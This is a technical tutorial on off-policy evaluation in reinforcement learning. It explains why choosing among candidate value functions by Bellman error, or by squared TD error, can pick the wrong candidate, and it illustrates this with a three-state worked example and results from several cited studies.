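# Choosing among candidate value functions from logged data by checking the Bellman equation

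## Logged data, target policies and competing value functions

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using only records of what happened under another. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. For example, a hospital may have years of records of how its doctors treated sepsis when somebody proposes a new treatment rule. Trying the rule on patients would show how good it is, but a bad rule would harm them. A simulator would be safer, but Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that it would have to simulate patients, and accurate simulators of people are hard to build. The hospital therefore has to evaluate the rule from its existing records.

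Many OPE methods compute their estimates from a value function, which assigns a number to every situation the decision-maker might face. Different methods, or the same method with different settings, produce different value functions. The evaluator then has to choose among them, but the logged data doesn't include the true values to check them against.

### States, policies and the Q-function

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in a state s, the decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the process moves at random to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. The expected return of a policy is then

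J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the average runs over starting states, the policy's actions and the random moves. The policy whose return one wants to know is the target policy. The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy.

A Q-function is any function that assigns a number to each state and action. The true Q-function of the target policy π, written Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For any Q-function f, f(s, π) is the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s. J(π) is then the average of Q^π(s, π) over the starting states.

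What makes Q^π tractable is that it satisfies an equation linking each state to the next. The Bellman operator T^π turns a Q-function f into a new one:

(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[f(s′, π)],

that is, the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of wherever the process goes next. The true Q-function comes out of this operation unchanged, Q^π = T^π Q^π, and no other function does. The reason is that T^π shrinks the largest gap between any two functions by a factor of γ or better. Two different functions that both stayed unchanged would have a gap that did not shrink. For the same reason, anyone who could apply T^π again and again, from any starting function whatever, would close in on Q^π.

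For example, suppose a process starts in state s0, where the reward is 0, and moves to A or B with probability 1/2 each. It then ends, with a reward of 10 at A or 0 at B. Each state has one action, and γ = 0.9. The true value is 10 at A, 0 at B, and 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5 at s0. Applying the Bellman operator to these values, written (4.5, 10, 0) in the order s0, A, B, leaves them unchanged.

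In practice, the transition probabilities are unknown, and the evaluator has only a log of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action the behaviour policy took there, the reward and the next state. Theorists usually treat the pairs (s, a) as independent draws from a data distribution μ, with r and s′ then generated by the process. Real logs come as whole trajectories, in which neighbouring transitions depend on each other. Some analyses allow for this dependence. For example, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, assume only that the logged states and actions form a stationary chain.

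### Importance sampling and its exponential variance

Importance sampling, the oldest way to use such a log, needs no value function. It multiplies the discounted return of each logged trajectory by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the target policy π to its probability under the behaviour policy b. The transition probabilities cancel, so the ratio is the product of π(a|s)/b(a|s) over all steps. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of J(π), provided b gives some probability to every action that π might take.

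The product of per-step ratios can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In Jiang and Xie's example, a process has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the target policy always takes the first. Over 20 steps, about one logged trajectory in a million agrees with the target policy throughout. That trajectory gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and every other one gets zero. Yet the problem is easy, because even a modest log contains many examples of both actions in the only state. In general, if the per-step ratio can be as large as C and the horizon is H steps, the number of trajectories needed for the standard guarantee grows like C^H. This number stays manageable when H is 1 or when the two policies are nearly the same.

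The collapse occurs at ordinary dataset sizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 trajectories from an A/B log in which every action had some chance of occurring. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted trajectories that would provide as much information, fell to about 1.5.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and its settings

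Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the product by imitating the Bellman operator. It begins with an arbitrary function g. For every logged transition it computes the target r + γg(s′, π), and it then fits a regression of these targets on state and action. Concretely, it looks within some function class (linear functions, say, or neural networks of a given shape) for the f that minimises the average over the log of

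(f(s, a) − r − γg(s′, π))².

The fitted f then replaces g, and the procedure repeats. Least-squares regression estimates the conditional average of the targets, which is T^π g, so each round approximately applies the Bellman operator. If the approximations are good enough, the sequence of fitted functions approaches Q^π.

The user has to choose the function class, the learning rate and the number of rounds, and these choices matter. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter linear class that contains Q^π. A larger class isn't necessarily safer, because each added function is a possible g for the next round, and the class must then also be able to fit that function's image under T^π.

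The main alternatives also have settings to choose. One can learn a model of the transitions and run the target policy inside it, but such models are usually scored by the distance between predicted and observed next states, which depends on how the coordinates are scaled, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) shows how much a setting can affect the error. Its estimator has a weight α that mixes a one-step and a two-step version of the Bellman equation. In one simulated environment, the mean squared error of the value estimates rose from 0.144 at α = 0 to 0.833 at α = 1. In another, a robotic task, the lowest error among the five weights tried came at α = 0.25. These comparisons used the true values. Without those, α must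 be chosen some other way, and the criteria that Biswas, Li and Zhu computed from logged data alone often missed the best setting.

### The circular tuning problem

One of the main uses of OPE is to tune algorithms that learn policies from logged data, since their settings strongly affect the results. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets and found that careful tuning often changes the ranking of the algorithms. A practitioner therefore cannot just pick the top algorithm from a published table and run it once. They need to train many candidate policies and, without a simulator, use OPE to find out which are good.

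OPE is used to choose the settings for training, but OPE has settings of its own that must also be chosen. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Using a second FQE to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second also has settings to choose.

Current medical work has the same gap. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a separate FQE model for each treatment policy under evaluation, each the average of three networks with different random initialisations. Averaging reduces the effect of the initialisation but cannot show whether the settings shared by the three networks were good. The study also needed an estimate of the behaviour policy, meaning the probability that a clinician would choose each action. It could select a model for this using validation data, because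 the log records what clinicians did. The FQE models cannot be checked in the same way, because the log does not record what would have happened under a policy nobody used.

Unchecked FQE can rank policies little better than chance. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) generated 90 policies for two Atari games by varying a learning algorithm's number of training steps and a parameter for how conservative its value estimates are. They estimated each policy's return with FQE on five evaluation datasets and compared the estimates with the policies' real performance. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The correlation was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. Ties aside, FQE ordered about 56% of pairs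 correctly on Seaquest and 51% on Breakout, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This result has two limitations. Each data point is a combination of a policy and an evaluation dataset, so the figures mix wrong orderings within a dataset with shifts between datasets. The figures also come from only one configuration of FQE. According to an appendix to the paper's longer version, *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), it is unclear how to do model selection for FQE, so the experiments fixed the network in advance. Another network might have ranked the policies well. An earlier study by Paine and colleagues, which trained 2,560 policies on ten continuous-control tasks, was more encouraging. According to Omi and colleagues, it found that FQE can often rank policies.

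FQE's results depend on the log as well as the settings. In the economics survey's experiment, the correlation between FQE's estimates and the true values was −0.04 with data from the A/B log, −0.33 with data from the incumbent policy alone, and 0.70 with data from a mixture of policies. A poor ranking can therefore come from poor settings or poor data, and the FQE output alone doesn't show which.

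### The selection problem

A rule that compares finished value functions directly, and has no sensitive settings of its own, would avoid this circularity. Liu, Zhao and colleagues consider one target policy π and m candidates, Q₁ to Q_m, each a Q-function that some OPE method has produced as an approximation of Q^π. The candidates are fixed, and how they were produced does not matter. A learned transition model can also supply a candidate, which is the Q-function of π in that model. A selector takes the candidates and a set of held-out transitions, independent of the data used to produce the candidates, and returns one candidate. No more data can be collected. The chosen candidate's average value over the starting states, with actions from π, should be close to J(π).

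Choosing among candidates is routine in ordinary supervised learning. With image classifiers, one measures the fraction of held-out labelled images that each misclassifies, and this fraction converges quickly to the true error rate. The corresponding quantity for value functions is the value error, a candidate minus the true Q-function Q^π, and computing it requires knowing Q^π. Jiang and Xie stress that even with good data and only two candidates, one of them exactly correct, the usual value-estimation methods cannot identify the correct one without an additional function class.

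The stated aim concerns a single number, so a candidate can meet it by luck if overestimates in some starting states cancel underestimates in others. Van der Laan and colleagues go further by bounding the chosen candidate's average squared value error over states and actions, which prevents errors from cancelling in this way.

Two conditions, coverage and realizability, come up often in this literature. Coverage is the extent to which the logged data include the states and actions that the target policy would visit. Realizability is the assumption that the true Q-function is among the candidates or, for a method that learns a function, in the class of functions the method searches.

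### Choosing an evaluator is not choosing a policy

This problem is easily confused with the one it serves, choosing the best of several policies, because the mathematics is similar and some papers use Bellman errors for both. When Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues select policies in this way, each candidate is an estimate of the optimal Q-function Q⋆, the expected return from acting as well as possible after the first action. Each candidate's policy is greedy, taking the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The Bellman operator therefore becomes R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)], with a maximum over actions in place of the average over the target policy's actions. Che (2025) sets out this form in *A Tutorial*.

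Their example of multiplying Q⋆ by 100 shows how choosing a policy differs from evaluating one. The scaled function keeps the actions in each state in the same order, so its greedy policy is still optimal and the function is good enough for choosing a policy. Evaluation requires accurate values, and as an estimate of that policy's return, the scaled function is wrong by a factor of 100.

In the worst case, choosing among policies is no easier than estimating their returns, even though choosing needs only an ordering. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove this by turning any reliable method for choosing policies into a method for evaluating them. They add a new starting state with two actions. One gives a known reward x and ends the episode, and the other follows the policy being evaluated. If the method chooses the known reward, the policy's return is at most about x; otherwise, it is at least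 about x. Repeating this with x set to the middle of the remaining range gives the return after a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. A method that could choose with far less data than evaluation requires would therefore contradict the lower bounds for evaluation, which grow exponentially with the horizon. Choosing can still be easy in particular cases. If all the policies are equally good, for example, any choice is right, however hard it is to estimate their returns.

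### Three candidates for the small process

We can use the process with states s0, A and B as an example of choosing among three candidate value functions. Suppose the log consists of complete episodes. Each episode contributes one transition from s0 and one from either A or B, so in the long run half the transitions start in s0, a quarter in A and a quarter in B.

| | s0 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
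| Reward and next step | 0, then A or B with probability 1/2 each | 10, then the end | 0, then the end |
| Weight in the data | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Q1 (correct) | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Q2 | 3.6 | 7 | 1 |
| Q3 | 6.5 | 12 | 2 |

Every episode starts in s0, so each candidate's first entry is its estimate of the return. Q1's estimate is correct, Q2's is 0.9 too low and Q3's is 2.0 too high. Realizability holds because Q1 is among the candidates, and coverage is complete because all three states appear in the log. There is only one action, so the target and behaviour policies are the same, and one could estimate the return by averaging the logged returns. The example deliberately omits any mismatch between policies but retains the random transition from s0.

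A person reading this log would also reject Q2 and Q3, because the transitions from A show a reward of 10 and neither candidate has a value of 10 there. This check works because A is a final state that appears often in the log. In a log of patients, hardly any state occurs twice, and most of a state's value comes from what happens several steps later. A selector for such data has to evaluate each candidate by how consistent its values are from one step to the next.

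## What a violation of the Bellman equation says about a candidate

The Bellman equation provides such a consistency check. It compares two estimates that come from the same candidate f. One is f(s, a), the candidate's value for a state and action. The other is (T^π f)(s, a), the expected reward plus the discounted value that f gives to the next state. Neither involves the true Q-function, and the comparison looks only one step ahead. The difference between them is the candidate's Bellman error,

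ε(s, a) = f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a).

The true Q-function has zero Bellman error everywhere, which suggests a simple selector that returns the candidate with the lowest mean squared Bellman error, the average of ε² over the data distribution μ. Van der Laan and colleagues call this selector Bellman-residual validation and trace it to papers from 2008 and 2011. We assume for now that the evaluator knows ε exactly, and set aside the separate difficulty of estimating it from a log with random transitions.

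### Only the true Q-function has zero error everywhere

The check would be of little use if wrong functions could also pass it. None can, because the Bellman operator shrinks the largest gap between any two Q-functions f and g. When the operator is applied to both, the expected rewards are the same and drop out of the difference:

(T^π f)(s, a) − (T^π g)(s, a) = γ · E[f(s′, π) − g(s′, π)].

An average cannot be larger than the largest thing in it. Writing ‖f − g‖ for the largest absolute gap between f and g over all states and actions, this gives ‖T^π f − T^π g‖ ≤ γ‖f − g‖. If f has zero Bellman error everywhere, then f = T^π f, and

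‖f − Q^π‖ = ‖T^π f − T^π Q^π‖ ≤ γ‖f − Q^π‖.

With γ below 1 the gap must be zero, so f = Q^π.

Nearly the same argument covers small violations. The gap between f and Q^π is at most the gap between f and T^π f plus the gap between T^π f and T^π Q^π. The second part is at most γ‖f − Q^π‖, and rearranging gives ‖f − Q^π‖ ≤ ‖ε‖/(1 − γ). A candidate whose Bellman error is tiny everywhere is therefore close to Q^π everywhere. Jiang and Xie note that this classical bound is hard to use in large state spaces. It requires the largest Bellman error over all states and actions, including those absent from the log, and the data only let us control average errors.

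### From Bellman errors to the error in the return

A version for averages starts from the value error, Δ = f − Q^π. By definition f = T^π f + ε, and Q^π = T^π Q^π. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

Δ(s, a) = ε(s, a) + γ · E[Δ(s′, π)].

This has the form of a Bellman equation in which ε plays the part of the reward and Δ the part of the Q-function. The value error at a state and action is therefore the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors that the target policy would meet from there on:

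Δ(s₀, a₀) = E[ε(s₀, a₀) + γε(s₁, a₁) + γ²ε(s₂, a₂) + …].

Now average both sides over the starting states and the target policy's first action. The left side becomes J_f − J(π), where J_f is the candidate's estimate of the return. For the right side, define the target policy's occupancy as

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t and the probabilities are those under the target policy. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancy add up to 1. The result is an exact identity:

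J_f − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_{d^π}[ε].

A candidate's error in estimating the target policy's return equals the discounted average of its Bellman errors over the states and actions the policy visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). This multiplier is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Bellman errors at states and actions the policy never visits don't affect the estimate. Elsewhere, positive and negative errors offset each other because the average keeps their signs.

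The log comes from μ and not from d^π, so the next step is to reweight: E_{d^π}[ε] = E_μ[(d^π/μ) · ε]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

|J_f − J(π)| ≤ √C/(1 − γ) · √(E_μ[ε²]), where C = E_μ[(d^π/μ)²] = E_{d^π}[d^π/μ].

The last factor in the bound is the root mean squared Bellman error. C is the average density ratio under the target policy. It equals 1 if the data distribution matches the occupancy, and it is infinite if the target policy visits a state and action that the data lack. (Finer measures of coverage can replace it.)

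This is a large improvement on importance sampling. In the one-state example, the importance weight grew to over a million in 20 steps, but the density ratio for the target policy's action is 2, so C = 2 for any horizon.

Since √C/(1 − γ) is the same for every candidate, the selector returns the candidate with the smallest bound, but that candidate does not necessarily have the smallest error.

### The three candidates again

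In the small process with states s0, A and B, Q2 is 3.6 at s0, 7 at A and 1 at B. At s0 the right side of the Bellman equation is 0.9 × (½ × 7 + ½ × 1) = 3.6, so Q2's Bellman error there is zero. The error is 7 − 10 = −3 at A and 1 − 0 = 1 at B. The data weights for s0, A and B are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the mean squared Bellman error is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 9 + ¼ × 1 = 2.5.

| | Bellman error at s0, A, B | Mean squared Bellman error | Bound on the error at s0 | Actual error at s0 |
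|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0, −3, 1 | 2.5 | 3.01 | −0.9 |
| Q3 | 0.2, 2, 2 | 2.02 | 2.70 | +2.0 |

The identity reproduces the last column. For Q2 the discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × (½ × (−3) + ½ × 1) = −0.9, and for Q3 it is 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.0. The bounds use the occupancies of the three states, which are 0.1, 0.045 and 0.045. The remaining 0.81 is for the time after the process ends, when no candidate has any error, so C needs to include only the three states and equals 0.0362.

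With all three candidates available, the selector correctly returns Q1. Without Q1, it returns Q3, even though Q3's error in estimating the return from the starting state is more than twice Q2's. Q3 is also less accurate on average over the data, with a squared value error of about 4.0, compared with about 2.9 for Q2.

Q3 does well on the Bellman error because all its values are too high by the same amount, 2. At s0 this excess appears on both sides of the Bellman equation and mostly cancels, leaving an error of 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. The error is the full 2 only at A and B, where the process ends and there is no next value to offset the excess. In a process with long episodes, final states make up a small share of the log, so few logged transitions show the full error.

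### Errors of the same sign cancel

This cancellation is the first of two objections that Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, raise against using the Bellman error as a substitute for the value error. Rearranging the recursion for Δ gives

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ · E[Δ(s′, π)],

so the Bellman error is small wherever the value error is about the same before and after a step.

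Two functions can both be wrong by 1 everywhere and still have very different Bellman errors. Suppose one adds 1 to the true value everywhere, and the other adds +1 or −1 at random in each state and action. At γ = 0.99, the first has a Bellman error of 0.01, and the second has an expected absolute Bellman error of 1. The first would have to add 100 to the true value, instead of 1, to have a Bellman error of 1.

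The candidate with the lower Bellman error can also have the higher value error. Suppose one function equals the true value plus k/(1 − γ), and another equals the true value plus or minus k(1 + γ), with the sign chosen at random. With k = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first function has a Bellman error of 1 and a value error of 100, while the second has an expected Bellman error of 1.99 and a value error of 1.99. Increasing k widens both gaps without limit.

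Fujimoto and colleagues also work out how far the two kinds of error can differ. If the largest absolute Bellman error is C_max, the largest absolute value error lies between C_max/(1 + γ) and C_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 1 therefore allows a value error from about 0.5 to 100. In any process, a candidate that differs from the true value function by the same constant everywhere reaches the upper bound. Their example for the lower bound has two states that lead to each other, with value errors of equal size and opposite sign, so the Bellman error at each state is 1 + γ times as large as the value error.

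They state the same bounds for averages over the target policy's occupancy, but the proof assumes that this occupancy stays the same after one more step of the policy. An occupancy that begins from given starting states usually changes. Consider a chain of 201 states, visited in order, with a Bellman error of 1 at the last state and zero at the others. The average value error over the occupancy is then 201 times the average Bellman error, about twice what the bound allows at γ = 0.99. For averages over a distribution that the policy leaves unchanged, the ratio does lie between 0.5 and 100.

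Keeping the signs of the Bellman errors repairs the criterion when the data come from the target policy. The identity then gives the value error exactly, which amounts to comparing the candidate's estimate with the average observed return. With data from another policy, the signed average requires the density ratio d^π/μ, which the evaluator does not know.

### Missing transitions leave wrong functions with zero error

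The second objection is that the log may not include every state and action the target policy can reach. The uniqueness proof requires the equation to hold at all of them. If the log lacks one, infinitely many wrong functions satisfy the equation exactly at the rest.

Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The log contains only the transition from the first state to the second. A function with the value K in the first state and K/γ in the second has a Bellman error of K − γ × K/γ = 0 on this log, whatever K is, but its value error in the first state is K. Conversely, a function with the values 0 and −K/γ has a Bellman error of K in the first state, even though its value there is exactly right.

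The same weakness would appear in the running example if the log contained no transitions from A or B. Q2 would then have a mean squared Bellman error of zero and tie with Q1, and C in the coverage bound would be infinite.

### What happened when networks minimised the Bellman error

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these problems arise with ordinary algorithms. They used five simulated robot tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), each with a fixed, fully trained controller as the target policy. Both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, so the TD error of a single transition equals the Bellman error, and random transitions cannot explain the results. They obtained the true value of a state and action by resetting the simulator to that pair and running the policy for 1,000 steps.

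They compared three ways of training a value network. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the network f to reduce the average of (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, a′))² over the log, where a′ is the target policy's action. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses the same loss but computes f(s′, a′) with a copy of the network, which it holds fixed while adjusting f and then updates. The Monte Carlo method ignores the Bellman equation and fits the network to observed returns, which requires data from the target policy itself.

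Lee and Yang (2026) observe in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* that researchers have studied direct minimisation less than dynamic programming, mainly because it is often less efficient in practice and harder to use without a model of the process. People still study it partly because it has a definite objective to minimise even when function approximation destroys the contraction property, in which case FQE can diverge.

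With a million transitions from the target policy, direct minimisation generally produced the lowest Bellman error, followed by FQE and then Monte Carlo. Direct minimisation also typically produced the highest value error. The order of the methods stayed the same when Fujimoto and colleagues cut the data to 50,000 transitions, trained ten times longer, or measured the errors on the training data.

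The value errors in this setting were all modest, at most 0.16 of the average true value for direct minimisation and 0.11 for FQE. Some were larger when the data came from behaviour policies that were noisy versions of the target policy. At noise level 0.1, for example, the behaviour policy took a uniformly random action 10% of the time and otherwise added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the target policy's action. The results for Humanoid were as follows.

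| Noise level | Direct minimisation: mean squared Bellman error | Direct minimisation: value error | FQE: mean squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With the first noisy dataset, the value error of direct minimisation rose from 6% to 69% of the average true value, while its Bellman error fell. Across all five tasks and five noise levels, direct minimisation's value error ranged from 0.36 to 0.81, and FQE's from 0.03 to 0.40. FQE diverged on several runs in two HalfCheetah settings. The experimenters left those runs out of the averages, so the figures for those settings somewhat understate FQE's error.

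The difference comes from actions missing from the log. A noisy log rarely contains the target policy's next action a′, so there is usually no transition to constrain f(s′, a′). Direct minimisation can therefore change that value to reduce the loss. FQE holds the value fixed during each regression, so its accuracy depends on how well the network generalises to unlogged actions, and on these tasks it did so fairly well.

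To separate the effect of cancellation from that of missing data, Fujimoto and colleagues trained all three methods on a complete trajectory of 1,000 transitions from the target policy, so no relevant data was missing. Each cell below gives the average absolute Bellman error and then the average absolute value error, in raw units.

| Task | Direct minimisation | FQE | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
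| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

On Hopper, the value error from direct minimisation was 77 times its Bellman error, not far from the theoretical limit of 100. For Monte Carlo, the ratio was between 0.7 and 1.5 on every task. Plots along the trajectory show that direct minimisation had a high ratio because it produced long stretches in which the value errors had the same sign and similar size, which makes the Bellman error small.

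### Does the objection apply to choosing among fixed candidates?

One could argue that these problems affect selection less than training. Training can search an enormous set of functions for one with a low Bellman error, and it will find the wrong functions that missing data and cancellation allow. Selection compares only a few finished functions, which don't change in response to their scores. If one of them is the true Q-function, its mean squared Bellman error is zero. If C is also finite, the coverage bound guarantees that any other candidate with zero error has the correct return too.

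The reply is sound when one candidate is exactly right, but it weakens quickly when the best candidate is only close. Suppose that one candidate is within δ of the true value everywhere. By the formula for ε, its Bellman error is at most (1 + γ)δ. The selector returns a candidate whose root mean squared Bellman error is no higher than that, so the error in the chosen candidate's return is at most

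√C · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · δ.

At γ = 0.99, even with C = 1, this bound is 199δ, and the selected candidate's error can come close to it. In the example of the two states that lead to each other, a candidate that is wrong by +1 in one state and −1 in the other has Bellman errors of +1.99 and −1.99. A second candidate that is 198 too high in both states has a Bellman error of 1.98, so the selector picks it. For the optimal Q-function, Lee and Yang prove upper and lower bounds on the squared Bellman error in terms of the squared value error. The ratio of their constants contains the square of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), the factor that gives 199 here.

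The experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues can also test selection if we treat the trained networks as fixed candidates. With noisy data there are 25 combinations of task and noise level, each with one average result for direct minimisation and one for FQE. In all 25, direct minimisation has the lower Bellman error but the higher value error, so selecting by average Bellman error would always pick the less accurate method, even where FQE's value error was only 3%. On the single complete trajectories, choosing the lowest Bellman error among the three methods finds the most accurate function on Ant and Humanoid but not on the other three tasks.

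These tests are hard because one of the candidates came from minimising the selector's criterion. An evaluator could leave such candidates out. Fujimoto and colleagues also report correlations between Bellman error and value error among functions from the same algorithm, trained on datasets with different amounts of noise. When they measured both errors on data from the target policy, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 for direct minimisation. For FQE, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 on four tasks, but the correlation on Humanoid was 0.11. Functions from one algorithm tend to have similar biases, which makes their Bellman errors more comparable.

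On data with noise level 0.1, the relationship no longer held. The correlations for direct minimisation were negative on all five tasks, from −0.46 to −0.83. For FQE they were 0.57 on HalfCheetah, 0.85 on Hopper, −0.90 on Walker2d, −0.60 on Ant and 0.20 on Humanoid. The FQE figures leave out, as outliers, the 30% of functions with the highest Bellman errors. Excluding them may understate the criterion's usefulness, since a selector could reject a diverged function by its huge Bellman error. Among the remaining functions, the criterion is unreliable even without candidates from direct minimisation. Using FQE's own loss as the score gave almost the same correlations.

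In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about Bellman errors. They attribute the errors' poor record to three possible causes: inaccurate estimates of the error, data with too little variety, and a set of candidates in which every Bellman error is too high. The first cause can't explain the results above, because the robot tasks are deterministic, but the other two could.

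Their own evidence concerns candidates for the optimal Q-function, which they judge by the return of each candidate's greedy policy. In a small simulated process, they compared 30 candidates, including the optimal Q-function. Candidates with Bellman errors near zero had returns close to the best possible. But among candidates with a higher mean squared Bellman error than the function that is zero everywhere, the one with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while another had a return of 0.953.

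The same thing happened with Atari games. Some of the candidates came from a shallow network whose Bellman errors were large at every stage of training. When only those were available, the selector chose functions much worse than the best of them. Zitovsky and colleagues note that trying many training configurations can supply candidates with a low Bellman error, but that scoring them all takes a lot of computation. They obtained such candidates without a wide search by using network architectures that had worked well for estimating the right side of the Bellman equation by regression, and by updating the fixed copy of the network that supplies the next-state values less often during training. Their theory also suggests that the criterion should work better for evaluating a policy than for choosing one, because it gives a tighter guarantee for the accuracy of the values than for the resulting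 policy. They therefore expected it to track the accuracy of FQE more closely, but did not test this.

The reply therefore holds only if at least one candidate has a low Bellman error; a low value error is not enough. How low the Bellman error must be depends on the other candidates. On the Humanoid data with noise level 0.5, where the average true value is several hundred, a new candidate would need a root mean squared Bellman error below about 0.26 to beat the function from direct minimisation. Beating the zero function is a much weaker requirement. In the running example, the zero function has a mean squared Bellman error of 25, and the selector still puts Q2 and Q3 in the wrong order, although their errors are only 2.5 and 2.02.

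## Why squared TD errors can pick the wrong candidate

So far the evaluator has known each candidate's Bellman error exactly. A log doesn't supply it, because (T^π f)(s, a) averages over every next state that could follow s and a, and a logged transition shows only one of them. The obvious substitute is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which replaces the average with what actually happened:

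δ = f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π).

A selector that averages δ² over the log and returns the candidate with the lowest average can reject the true Q-function in favour of a wrong one, and more data doesn't help. Its advantage is that it needs only the log and the candidate to compute δ for every transition, with no extra model and no settings to tune.

### Squaring adds a variance term

For a fixed state s and action a, (T^π f)(s, a) is defined as the average of r + γf(s′, π) over the possible rewards and next states. The average of the TD error δ is therefore f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a), which is the Bellman error ε(s, a). A single TD error is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error, though it may be far off.

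Its square is not an unbiased estimate of ε². The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

E[δ² | s, a] = ε(s, a)² + Var(r + γf(s′, π) | s, a).

The term f(s, a) contributes no variance because it is the same number whatever happens next. If the reward is also fixed by s and a, only the next value varies. Averaging over the data distribution μ then gives

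E_μ[δ²] = E_μ[ε²] + γ² · E_μ[Var(f(s′, π) | s, a)].

The mean squared TD error is the mean squared Bellman error plus γ² times the average conditional variance of the next value. This extra term depends on the candidate, and it is small for one that gives similar values to all the states that might come next, even if their true values are very different.

Ordinary regression also has a noise term, but there it does no harm. As Jiang and Xie explain, the noise in the labels is the same for every predictor, so the predictor with the lowest squared error is still the best one. In the TD error, the candidate supplies part of its own label. (Random rewards alone would be harmless too, since their variance adds the same amount to every candidate's score. If the reward and the next state vary together, however, their covariance also depends on the candidate.)

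FQE avoids the problem within each round because it holds the function g in the targets fixed, so the target noise is the same for every function it considers. Comparing the final losses of separate FQE runs brings the problem back, because each run has its own targets. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the corresponding method for learning policies, where choosing a function class by its loss favours classes that produce targets with low variance.

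### The wrong candidate wins on every log

In the running example, the only random transition is the one from s0 to A or B. The true Q-function, Q1, is 4.5 at s0, and the discounted next value is 9 at A or 0 at B. The TD error at s0 is therefore −4.5 or +4.5, and its square is 20.25 either way. Transitions from s0 make up half the data and Q1 has no TD error elsewhere, so its mean squared TD error is 10.125.

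Q2 gives A and B closer values, 7 and 1. Its TD error at s0 is either 3.6 − 6.3 = −2.7 or 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7, and the square is 7.29 in both cases. The weighted average of its squared errors at s0, A and B is ½ × 7.29 + ¼ × 9 + ¼ × 1 = 6.145.

| | Mean squared Bellman error | Added variance term | Mean squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | 0 | 10.125 | 10.125 |
| Q2 | 2.5 | 3.645 | 6.145 |
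| Q3 | 2.02 | 10.125 | 12.145 |

With unlimited data, the selector returns Q2. A wrong candidate has a lower mean squared TD error than the true Q-function whenever its mean squared Bellman error is smaller than its reduction in the variance term. Q2 has a mean squared Bellman error of 2.5 and reduces the variance term by 6.48. Q3 doesn't reduce the variance term, because it adds 2 to the values of both A and B and leaves the gap between them at 10.

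In each episode, Q1's squared TD errors add up to 20.25. Q2's add up to 16.29 if the episode goes through A and 8.29 if it goes through B. Q2 therefore has the lower total on any log of one or more complete episodes, so the result is not due to bad luck in sampling.

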